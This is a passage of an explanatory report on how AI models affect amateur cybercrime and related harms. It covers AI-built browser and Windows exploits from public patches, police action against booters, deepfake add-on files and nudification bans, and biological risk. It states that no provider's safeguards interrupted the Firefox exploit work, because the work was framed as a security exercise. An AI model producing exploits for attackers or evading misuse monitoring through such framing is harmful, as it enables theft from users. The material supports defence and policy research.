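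*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model a copy of the current Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

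GLM-5.3 managed this for all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Versions stayed current for about a week on average, so an attacker who needed two days would have had about five days left to use the exploit.

For the most recent versions of Firefox, reading the published fixes wasn't enough. Firefox limits what a web page can do even after an attacker has taken control of part of the browser, and the model needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past these limits. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Attacks on later versions should therefore be harder, though nobody knows by how much.

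The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money, but they are sophisticated themselves and spent over $100,000 on Firefox, much of it on preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal might spend less, since he could test his exploit on an ordinary copy of Firefox. A beginner would still have to know that unreleased fixes were worth looking for, but the researchers have now published that idea, and it can be explained in one sentence.

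The same method failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a newer model might succeed. They tested only one model on one kind of attack, and they make no claim about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall.

No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers used commercial services rather than their own hardware. They had described the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker would.

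An exploit that costs $1,000 and might last five days would make more sense for the seller of an exploit kit than for a bored teenager, because the seller could spread the cost across 100 customers at $10 each. The Blackhole kit relied mostly on flaws that software makers had already patched, and it still infected around a tenth of visitors. A kit with exploits for the current version of a browser could also infect people who had installed every update.

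Closed models could do similar work a few months earlier. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. They tested part of the browser on its own, which is easier than attacking all of Firefox. They also gave it 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and it again produced eight full exploits, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of machines, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

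One remedy is for software makers to release faster, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Another is to keep fixes private until they're ready to ship, though this is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors expect to see every change. In 2004, Bruce Schneier warned in HITBSecNews that security based on secrecy is fragile because it disappears as soon as the secret gets out, but he was talking about hiding flaws instead of fixing them. Hiding a finished fix for three days is much less risky, and if the secret gets out early, the maker can release the fix at once.

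### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found several PHP bugs that looked worrying but nobody could exploit, so the maintainers left them alone. Two years later a security team called Calif used AI to build exploits that could take over a web server. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade.

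The maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October 2026. Word had leaked early, and security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches were out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Many site owners shut their websites down until they could update. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this downtime was a precaution and doesn't show that anybody had hacked those sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026).

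According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI told The Next Web that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is the best case for AI in defence, and it seems to have been true here, though only just. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the reaction was mass hysteria. As with Michelangelo, we can't know what would have happened without the warnings. But people had only guessed at how many PCs carried Michelangelo, whereas most websites undoubtedly ran PHP and working exploits existed. Given that risk, it was reasonable to shut a site for a few hours.

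The episode also makes it look risky to leave bugs that seem impossible to exploit, as maintainers with limited time have long done. "Impossible" has usually meant that no expert had managed it in the time available. In the Windows test, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

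### More flaws than anyone can fix

People using AI are finding security flaws much faster than before. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

Even if the share stays steady, the number of flaws that attackers use rises with the total. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers use, while the 2025 total of under 50,000 would have included fewer than 700. Defenders have to find and deal with twice as many dangerous flaws among twice as many harmless ones. The figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million.

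Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). This made little difference to most Windows users, because one monthly update contains all the fixes. Fixing so many flaws was an enormous amount of work for Microsoft, but it has thousands of engineers and its own AI tools.

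Smaller projects are struggling. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Some of the others may have a fix that nobody has recorded, and many reports were probably recent. But a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't deal with dozens of serious reports a month, even if each one is correct.

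Anthropic doesn't publish the details of unfixed flaws, so attackers can't look up the ones in this backlog. But GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt that needed it. If different models tend to find the same flaws, an attacker with an open-weight model can find many of those 4,866 without seeing anyone's reports. Maintainers would then have to fix them within the capability lag, which was recently about four to seven months.

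### Who gains

Mozilla is the most optimistic of the large software makers. Its *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one hole, while defenders have to cover everything. If AI makes it inexpensive to find all the holes, that advantage shrinks. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that one of the bugs disclosed that spring was 20 years old. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

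Five months later GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox in a row. This suggests that there were more flaws than one very thorough search could find. It doesn't refute Holley, who was talking about the long run, and Firefox would have been easier to attack with those 271 flaws still in it. Attackers can also study every fix, so a large round of fixes can make the patch gap more dangerous for a while. In the long run large vendors probably gain more than attackers, because they can search their code before release, when attackers can't, and automatic updates reach most of their users within days.

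How well small organisations keep up with attacks depends on who does their patching. A shop that keeps its records with a large cloud company has that company's engineers to do it. A shop that runs its own website on an old copy of PHP has to hear about the problem, find time to install the update and hope that it doesn't break the checkout page. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations might use AI agents to find and patch flaws in software they've bought, without waiting for its maker. This would suit a bank, but a small firm would have trouble telling whether such a patch was any good, just as beginners have always had trouble judging code they didn't write.

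Devices that never get updates are in the worst position. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial controls, medical devices and household gadgets, and Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. An attacker has years to exploit a camera that will never get another update, so the cost of building the exploit matters more than whether it takes an hour or a month. Thousands of router and camera models have known flaws, but most were never worth an expert's time to attack because too few people owned each one. At $1,000 or less per exploit, many of them would be worth attacking.

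Most owners of these devices don't know there is anything to fix. A year after Blaster, researchers were still seeing attacks from infected machines on tens of thousands of networks, even though millions of people had downloaded Microsoft's free removal tool.

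## Arrests, takedowns and dissuasion

When one company patches its computers, an attacker can look for another that hasn't. Police try to stop the attackers themselves by arresting them, shutting down the services they use, or persuading people not to start. They have used all of these methods on amateurs since the 1990s, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Five virus writers and how police found them

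| Writer | Age | What led police to him | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Pile, Britain (Pathogen and Queeg) | 26 at sentencing | He signed his work "the Black Baron," but how police linked the name to him is unclear | Unauthorized access and modification, and inciting others to spread viruses | 18 months in prison, 1995 |
| David Smith, US (Melissa) | 30 | AOL's records of the account that posted the virus | Spreading a virus | 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, 2002 |
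| Onel de Guzman, Philippines (ILOVEYOU) | 24 | Internet providers' records, which led to his flat | Theft and credit-card fraud, later dropped | No trial |
| Jeffrey Lee Parson, US (a Blaster variant) | 18 | His online alias and his own website | Intentionally damaging computers | 18 months in prison, 2005 |
| Sven Jaschan, Germany (Sasser) | 18 | Acquaintances who wanted a reward | Computer sabotage and altering data | 21 months, suspended, and 30 hours of community service, 2005 |

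Parson made himself easy to identify by naming his worm's file after his alias, "teekid," and making infected computers contact his website. The FBI arrested him about two weeks later. Jaschan had told acquaintances what he had done, and they approached Microsoft, which eventually paid two informants $250,000. Smith became an informant after his arrest, and court papers later showed that he had given the FBI the name of the man who wrote the Anna Kournikova worm.

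Traces in files also provided good leads, though they can mislead. Microsoft Word used to give each document an identifier tied to the computer that created it, and Melissa's seemed to match files by a virus writer called VicodinES. One of the messages that Gordon collected cites the match as proof that VicodinES wrote Melissa, but the courts convicted Smith. A document can keep its original identifier after someone else copies and edits it, so the match was weak proof of who wrote the virus.

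De Guzman's case shows that finding the right person may not be enough. Police reached his flat within days, but the Philippines had no law against releasing malware. Its legislature passed one in June 2000, too late to apply to him, and prosecutors dropped the case that August. The United States couldn't have him extradited because what he did hadn't been a crime in the Philippines at the time. Twenty years later he admitted to a journalist that he had written the worm.

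These cases are weak evidence of an ordinary virus writer's chance of getting caught. Most followed outbreaks that made headlines around the world, so police had strong reasons to pursue them. Even then, nobody was ever charged with writing Code Red or the original Blaster, although Microsoft offered $250,000 for Blaster's author too. People who didn't sign their code or talk about it were caught much less often.

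### The scene after Melissa

Smith's arrest frightened other virus writers for a while. They wiped their hard drives and lost many of their websites. The site of the Codebreakers, one of the best-known groups, went offline during the investigation. Gordon reports that it came back at a new address, registered to someone who falsely claimed to represent the antivirus company Data Fellows, and then disappeared again. One writer complained that his page had been closed, while another boasted that his server was still running and invited everyone to use it.

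Gordon didn't count new viruses before and after the arrest, so it isn't clear whether people wrote fewer or just talked about it less. ILOVEYOU appeared just over 13 months after Melissa, and it came from a country where Smith's arrest would have meant very little.

### Counting attacks after police action

Booters, services that rent out denial-of-service attacks, are much easier to study because researchers can count the attacks every week. Collier, Thomas and colleagues did this in *Booting the Booters* (2019), using two sources of data. Decoy servers, which booters mistook for machines they could bounce traffic off, recorded the victims of such attacks for five years. The other source was booters' own websites, many of which advertise a running total of attacks. The researchers checked these totals for signs that they were made up and excluded one booter whose figures were too often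 multiples of 1,000.

They then fitted a model to the weekly attacks on the decoys from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal changes, since attacks rise in the school holidays. In five periods, attacks fell well below the model's predictions. Each period came soon after a police action, a court case or, in one instance, a forum's decision to ban booters.

| Event | Date | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
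|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, and other events | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. The deepest drop coincided with the Mirai sentencing, but other things were disrupting the market at the time, and the drop ranged from nearly half in Poland to almost nothing in Russia. The drop after the vDOS sentencing lasted only three weeks. Attacks didn't fall noticeably after some other sentences, including that of a British teenager who got 24 months, later reduced to 21, for running Titanium Stresser, whose customers had reportedly launched 1.7 million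 attacks.

The police seizure of Webstresser, then the largest booter, helped briefly. Several small booters that had been reselling its attacks also closed, but new ones appeared within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation.

The FBI's operation in December 2018 had a longer-lasting effect. It took seven booters offline at once, including two of the three largest. The remaining one of those three ended up with about 60 per cent of the market, and one of the closed booters returned in March 2019 under a similar name.

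The closure of HackForums' booter section had the longest-lasting effect of all the interventions, although it involved no seizure of booter servers. The forum's owner shut the section after a phone call from an FBI agent. Customers could no longer compare booters in one place, and newcomers had more trouble finding one that worked.

One weakness is that Collier and colleagues found the drops first and looked for explanations afterwards. Police were so active in those years that some event was likely to fall near any drop. But the differences between countries make coincidence less likely. Webstresser's seizure had strong effects in the US and much of Europe, though no clear effect in Russia, where users had less reason to fear arrest.

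### Advertisements for people looking for a booter

The cheapest measure also seemed to be one of the best. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements that warned young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on both the UK and the US had grown throughout 2017. While the advertisements ran, attacks on the US grew faster and attacks on the UK levelled off, not rising again until August. Because UK attacks levelled off instead of falling, Collier and colleagues think the advertisements deterred new users but had little effect on existing customers. They think people new to booters had believed the services were harmless and more or less legal, and learned otherwise from the advertisements.

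Later campaigns didn't repeat this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. It compared the change in attacks on each campaign's country with the change in similar countries that had no advertisements. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during one in the Netherlands. Google cut the Norwegian campaign short for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

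The British result may have been partly luck. The NCA was also visiting suspects at home at the time, and these visits may have contributed. The British advertisements also all emphasized the law, while in some later ones gamers were asked whether they wanted to spoil their friends' fun.

But the later study's method would not have detected a modest effect. In one booter's records, only 48 per cent of attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If advertisements persuaded a fifth of Dutch customers to stop, attacks on the Netherlands would fall by about 10 per cent, which is too little for the method to distinguish from chance. Even the estimated 27 per cent drop in Denmark wasn't statistically significant. A campaign costs only a few thousand pounds, so a small effect would be enough to justify running one.

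### Bigger takedowns, similar results

In December 2022 police in several countries seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped police choose the targets, found that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the fall. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, with no clear effect.

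Over half of the booters seized in December came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May came back. The returning booters drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered, so customers must have gone elsewhere. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

The NCA also set up fake booter sites that showed a warning to anyone who tried to register. The sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but they were meant to make customers distrust every booter, and forum members started warning each other about the fake sites. By then, the belief that booting was legal had largely faded from the forums. Some operators gave up, and one advertised himself as a programmer for hire.

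Other criminal services recover too. Uren describes how Endgame, an international police operation, disrupted Bumblebee, a program for delivering malware, in May 2024. Bumblebee was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. He compares the work to mowing a lawn, because it has to be repeated. Customers still lost time rebuilding their attacks around something else, so the disruption is quite useful if police keep coming back.

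### Steering young offenders into legal work

Jaschan got a job at a German security company while awaiting trial. Several police forces now try to steer young hackers toward similar work before they do serious damage. British police send warning letters, visit people at home and invite some of them to workshops, where they hear about the law, the victims and careers in security.

*An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey sent to 182 people who had received a police visit or letter or attended a workshop. Of the 23 who completed it, most had got involved for fun or for the challenge, and only two for money. Twenty answered a question about their behaviour since, and 14 of them reported no further offences. Three of the other six had been to a workshop and three hadn't, so there was no sign that workshops worked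 better than a visit or a letter. People who ignored the warnings were probably less likely to complete the survey.

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) covers far more people. Of the 1,041 referred to the agency's scheme between 2017 and 2025, six (0.58 per cent) later had a proven computer misuse offence and 144 (13.8 per cent) had a proven offence of any kind. The agency points out that this is about half the rate in its comparison groups.

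Those comparisons are weak, as the agency partly admits. The 29 per cent figure for all crime comes from people who already had a caution or conviction, while the scheme also takes people who have only shown signs of getting involved. For computer crime, the agency used a survey in which 1.14 per cent of teenagers admitted to persistent offending. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, a range that includes the survey's figure. Police also miss most computer crime, and many of these young people would have stopped offending as they got older without any help.

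The Dutch programme Hack_Right places young first offenders with organisations that teach them ethical hacking. When The Hague University of Applied Sciences evaluated it, 14 pilots had finished and the programme was still under development. Schiks, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2024) write in *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers* that there is not yet an effective way to prevent reoffending in this group.

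Such schemes could do harm. In a Dutch experiment that assigned young offenders at random to a restorative justice programme, Groot and Maassen van den Brink found that the programme made reoffending within a year 39 per cent more likely, which would raise the rate from 17.1 to about 24 per cent. That programme wasn't for hackers, and a placement at a security company may be much better, but nobody can tell without a similar experiment, which Bada and colleagues recommend running.

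### When the tool is on someone's own computer

A booter's customers open accounts, pay, and send every attack through the booter's servers, so police can stop many attacks by seizing one business. They can often find its owner through the companies he depends on. In 2018 they traced one operator through his account with Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and a Google account linked to it. The booter may also have a list of its customers. After somebody leaked the database of a booter called LizardStresser, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had registered.

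The developer of a closed AI model has similar records and, unlike the operator of a booter, no wish to protect criminals. It can look for misuse, close accounts and inform the police. Misuse is hard to notice, though, because criminal hacking can look just like authorized testing, as it did in Addis Ababa. A victim's complaint can settle which it was. Once a company reports a break-in, police can ask the developer which account was attacking it that night, even if no filter flagged the attack. If the account was stolen, it will lead them to the wrong person at first, but it still gives them a lead.

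Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account to close, and seizing the website that offered the weights wouldn't affect existing copies. The FBI's seizures reduced attacks for ten weeks because customers needed the booters' servers, whereas a downloaded model runs without its developer's. Prosecuting the supplier is also unlikely to help. Pile's incitement charge made sense because he had published a program for disguising viruses, but most open-weight developers are ordinary companies with mostly law-abiding users. Imprisoning Pile also didn't remove existing copies of his program.

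Police keep some of this power over the largest models, which most amateurs can run only on rented hardware. A company that hosts a model for its customers could watch for misuse much as the developer of a closed model does, though no provider interrupted Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. A company that rents out only the hardware may not see what the customer is doing, but it can usually tell police who paid. Monitoring and payment records will both matter less as models that fit on a home computer improve.

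The attack itself is still visible, because it leaves records on the network it uses to reach the victim's computers, and a thief has to collect a ransom or find a buyer. Agent software also tends to keep logs of its sessions, which is how researchers learned so much about the attackers in Addis Ababa and elsewhere. If police search a suspect's laptop, they may find an hour-by-hour account of the crime in his own words, which would be excellent evidence against him but wouldn't help them identify him in the first place.

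Attackers will probably still get caught for some of the old reasons. People who attack computers to impress others have to tell them about it, and careless people who use a model can still make mistakes such as editing a CV on a hacked server. But informants may become rarer if teenagers discuss their plans only with a model on their own computers. Jaschan's acquaintances could report him because he had talked to them.

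Closing markets should still hinder people motivated by money, though not those motivated by a grudge. The HackForums ban worked without removing the booters' equipment, so closing a market for stolen data could work even if the thieves keep their models.

Warnings can also continue, but it is harder to know where to put them. Someone who searches for "booter" almost certainly wants one, while most people looking for an AI model to download want it for something legal. The message would also have to change, because many booter customers didn't realize they were breaking the law, but hardly anyone thinks it is legal to break into a company's server. Some people may believe, though, that nobody can trace an attack if the model runs on their own machine, and an advertisement could correct that.

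Police can warn people by visit or letter only if they know whom to contact. In 2014 British police visited 80 people who had bought Blackshades, a program for taking over other people's computers, and wrote to many more. Buyers could keep the program, as they could a downloaded model, but they had paid for it, so there was a list of buyers. Free model weights leave no such list. Even a complete list of downloaders would be little use, because if one in 10,000 were planning a crime, police would have to visit 9,999 innocent people to be sure of warning that one.

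## Sexual images and biological harm

After a break-in, a company can patch the flaw, change its passwords and restore its files from a backup. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her can't repair the damage that way, and people facing a new disease may wait a year or more for a vaccine. Open-weight models could contribute to both kinds of harm. There is already plenty of evidence on fake images, and the harm looks worse than the malware record would suggest, but there is much less evidence on biological harm, and malware is a poor guide to it.

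### How a small file captures a likeness

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. Many people make them with open-weight image models, which turn a written description into a picture. Two popular families are Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and Flux, released in August 2024. These models can generate images of people in general, but they can't depict a particular stranger until someone trains them further on photographs of that person.

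Retraining a whole model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. If *W* is the table of weights in one layer of the model, the adapted layer is

*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, thin table and *A* is a short, wide one. Multiplied together, they make a table the same size as *W*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows deep, they contain about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1 per cent as many.

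The result is a small file that anyone with the original model can download and add to it. Many of these files are harmless, such as those imitating a style of drawing. But *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that a few dozen photographs and a good home computer were enough to make a file that reproduces a person's likeness. Many people have posted at least that many photographs of themselves online.

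### Almost 15 million downloads

Hawkins and colleagues counted these files on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Uploaders can tag a file "Celebrity," which nearly always means it produces realistic pictures of a named person. By the end of 2024 the site had 34,439 such files, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Uploads jumped in the month Flux came out and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024.

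Of the 100 most popular files, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians. The researchers also went through 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, on Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face. About 2,080 of them were for making deepfakes, and 96 per cent of those targeted women. Some of the targets were hardly famous, including the subject of a "Celebrity" file who had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

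The study can't show how many downloads led to sexual images, because the researchers looked only at names, tags and descriptions and didn't generate any pictures. Just 14.5 per cent of the celebrity files had the tag "sexy," and some users presumably wanted non-sexual pictures. But Civitai bans sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid obvious labels, and an interest in non-sexual pictures wouldn't explain why nearly all the targets are women. The count also leaves out files shared privately.

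Two surveys cited in the study suggest that sexual deepfakes have reached many schools. In the United States, 15 per cent of high-school students had heard of one that showed somebody connected with their school. In the UK, 13 per cent of teenagers had some experience of one. Neither figure measures how many teenagers make these images, and hundreds of students can hear about a single case in a large school.

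### A kit that nearly always works

As with the virus construction kits of the 1990s, a few people do the skilled work and many others use the result. The celebrity files came from 2,804 uploaders. One uploaded 975 files, and about half uploaded only one. Civitai lets users tip uploaders, but tips for all the celebrity files came to only about $1,500, or roughly four cents a file. Most uploaders therefore probably wanted something other than money, perhaps the approval of other hobbyists, which Gordon thought mattered a lot to virus writers. People who make fake nudes of someone they know are more likely to want to humiliate that person.

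The biggest difference from viruses made with kits is that attempts to make fake sexual images succeed more often. A virus had to run properly, escape notice and reach other computers, and very few did all three. Someone making a fake image only has to make it look convincing, without getting past any defences or finding a way to collect money, and the harm begins as soon as other people see it.

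The number of victims should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. The increase may be smaller, since many people choose the same celebrities and some never show the pictures to anyone. Even so, the expectation that easier tools lead to more damage fits fake images much better than it fits malware.

Victims also benefit less when the people who make these pictures grow out of it. Most teenagers who make them may well stop, as many young virus writers did, but the pictures can keep circulating for years. The Brain virus died out when people stopped starting their PCs from floppy disks, but any phone can display an old photograph. Meeting a victim persuaded the student in Gordon's study to stop, but this may be less likely to work on someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate, because they already know who will be hurt.

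Open-weight models aren't the only source of these images. Hughes and colleagues point to Grok, an image generator built into the social network X. In early 2026, people used it to make sexualized and violent pictures of real people without an add-on file. A product like that can reach far more casual users than a file that takes some effort to set up, but its owner can also change it for everyone at once.

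### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Girls made up 97 per cent of the children in the illegal AI images.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity's analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025. That comparison makes the growth look more sudden than it was, because 2025 seems to have been a low year for still images. Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) puts the 2025 total for images and videos together at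 14 per cent above the previous year's, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them images. Still images therefore fell by roughly a third in 2025, while videos rose sharply. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's images will exceed the 2024 figure by about 80 per cent.

These figures depend on where the analysts look, and they don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made with apps. But the charity blames add-on files for much of the growth. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. The files are small and work offline, so removing one from a website doesn't delete the copies people already have.

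Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Under-18s in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves blocked. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of pictures that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software. The service can limit how far a picture spreads, but classmates who have already seen it may still remember it.

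### What hosts can do

Deepfakes target people rather than software that a company can patch, so the closest equivalent to a safer default is probably a website that refuses to host files for making them. In the hand-checked sample, these files made up about 18 per cent of the variants on Civitai but only 4 per cent of those on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent. Civitai's rules dealt mainly with the pictures shown on the site, so an uploader could offer a deepfake file as long as the sample images were decent.

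The two sites also attract different users, so the difference between them can't be due to the rules alone. Hugging Face also didn't enforce its rules very thoroughly, since the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake files there. Civitai offers better evidence that enforcement works. It bans realistic depictions of children and had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no files there for making realistic pictures of minors.

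Closing a popular source can put off newcomers, as it did when HackForums shut its booter section, though determined offenders can go elsewhere, as the dark-web forum shows. Because so few people supply so many of the files, banning a few hundred accounts would remove a large share of them, but it would not undo the 14.9 million existing downloads.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Nudification sites and apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. As with booters, the customer doesn't have to install or understand the tool. These services are also cheap. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that a user can get the first few pictures free after giving an email address.

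The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering an AI system intended for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child abuse material. The ban also covers general-purpose systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring for abuse.

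Most of the services were still working on the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers. Mantzarlis reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that people in at least two EU countries could still open nine of the biggest sites. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes how Mantzarlis and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, tested the ten most popular sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight removed at least some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment. The only safeguard they found was a checkbox where users confirmed that they had consent. Shultz said the ban was working as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition."

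One day is too soon to judge the law. Regulators have some power over these businesses, and the maximum fine is 35 million euros. A site also needs a web address, visitors and usually a way to take payments, and the companies that provide those services can drop it. Blocked sites will probably return under new names with fewer visitors, as booters did. Booter customers soon went elsewhere, but a teenager acting on impulse may not search as long.

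The ban has much less effect on downloaded files. It requires the developer of an open-weight image model to take reasonable precautions, but it takes into account how the developer released the model and specifically mentions open-source releases. The precautions have to withstand misuse that doesn't involve "significant technical modification," so a developer is probably not responsible for everything people do by retraining the model. It is less clear whether using a ready-made add-on file counts as a significant modification, because using one takes so little skill.

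The regulation also prohibits using AI systems to make these images, but the AI Act's rules for users don't apply to people acting privately and non-professionally. A teenager doing this at home would instead fall under ordinary criminal law, and the authorities usually wouldn't find out until someone shared a picture.

Some countries have gone further and outlawed AI models designed to produce images of child abuse. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute such models, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The bill before Parliament in March also covered possession. A possession offence lets police act on a file they find on a suspect's computer, even if they can't prove that he made anything with it. Extending this offence to models that generate images of adult celebrities would be harder,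 because some people use them to make legal pictures.

### Why biology is different

Some researchers worry that AI models could help people create or spread dangerous diseases. The history of amateur malware is a poor guide to this risk, partly because the motives differ. Teenagers wrote viruses to impress their friends, and criminals hijacked computers to make money. A contagious disease serves neither purpose and could kill the attacker's own family, which leaves the few people who want to kill on a large scale.

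Accidents could involve a wider group. Robert Morris didn't mean to slow down thousands of computers, and a curious amateur working with biological material might not mean to infect anyone. But biology takes materials, equipment, somewhere to work and a lot of practice, while writing a virus in 1988 took only a computer. Each of these requirements can put off people who are merely curious, and suppliers can check who is buying. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

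Defence is also much slower in biology than in software. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches within days of the first leaks, and administrators could install them the same afternoon. The first covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, and factories then had to make billions of doses.

At worst, one successful biological attack could also do more harm than every computer worm in history. NotPetya may have cost $10 billion, but a pandemic can kill millions of people.

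This makes it hard to decide how much a small increase in risk matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year, although nobody would succeed in 4,999 years out of 5,000. If AI models doubled each person's chance, the expected toll would rise to 400, but decades could pass without any sign of the change. Malware researchers could learn from thousands of minor outbreaks before Melissa, but nobody can wait for that sort of evidence about pandemics.

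### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can, however, test whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. Many studies of biological risk test people or models only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave written questions to ten people without a scientific background, and programming and agent tasks to 47 people who had one. Studies like this measure whether AI helps people find the right answer, but not whether they could do the laboratory work.

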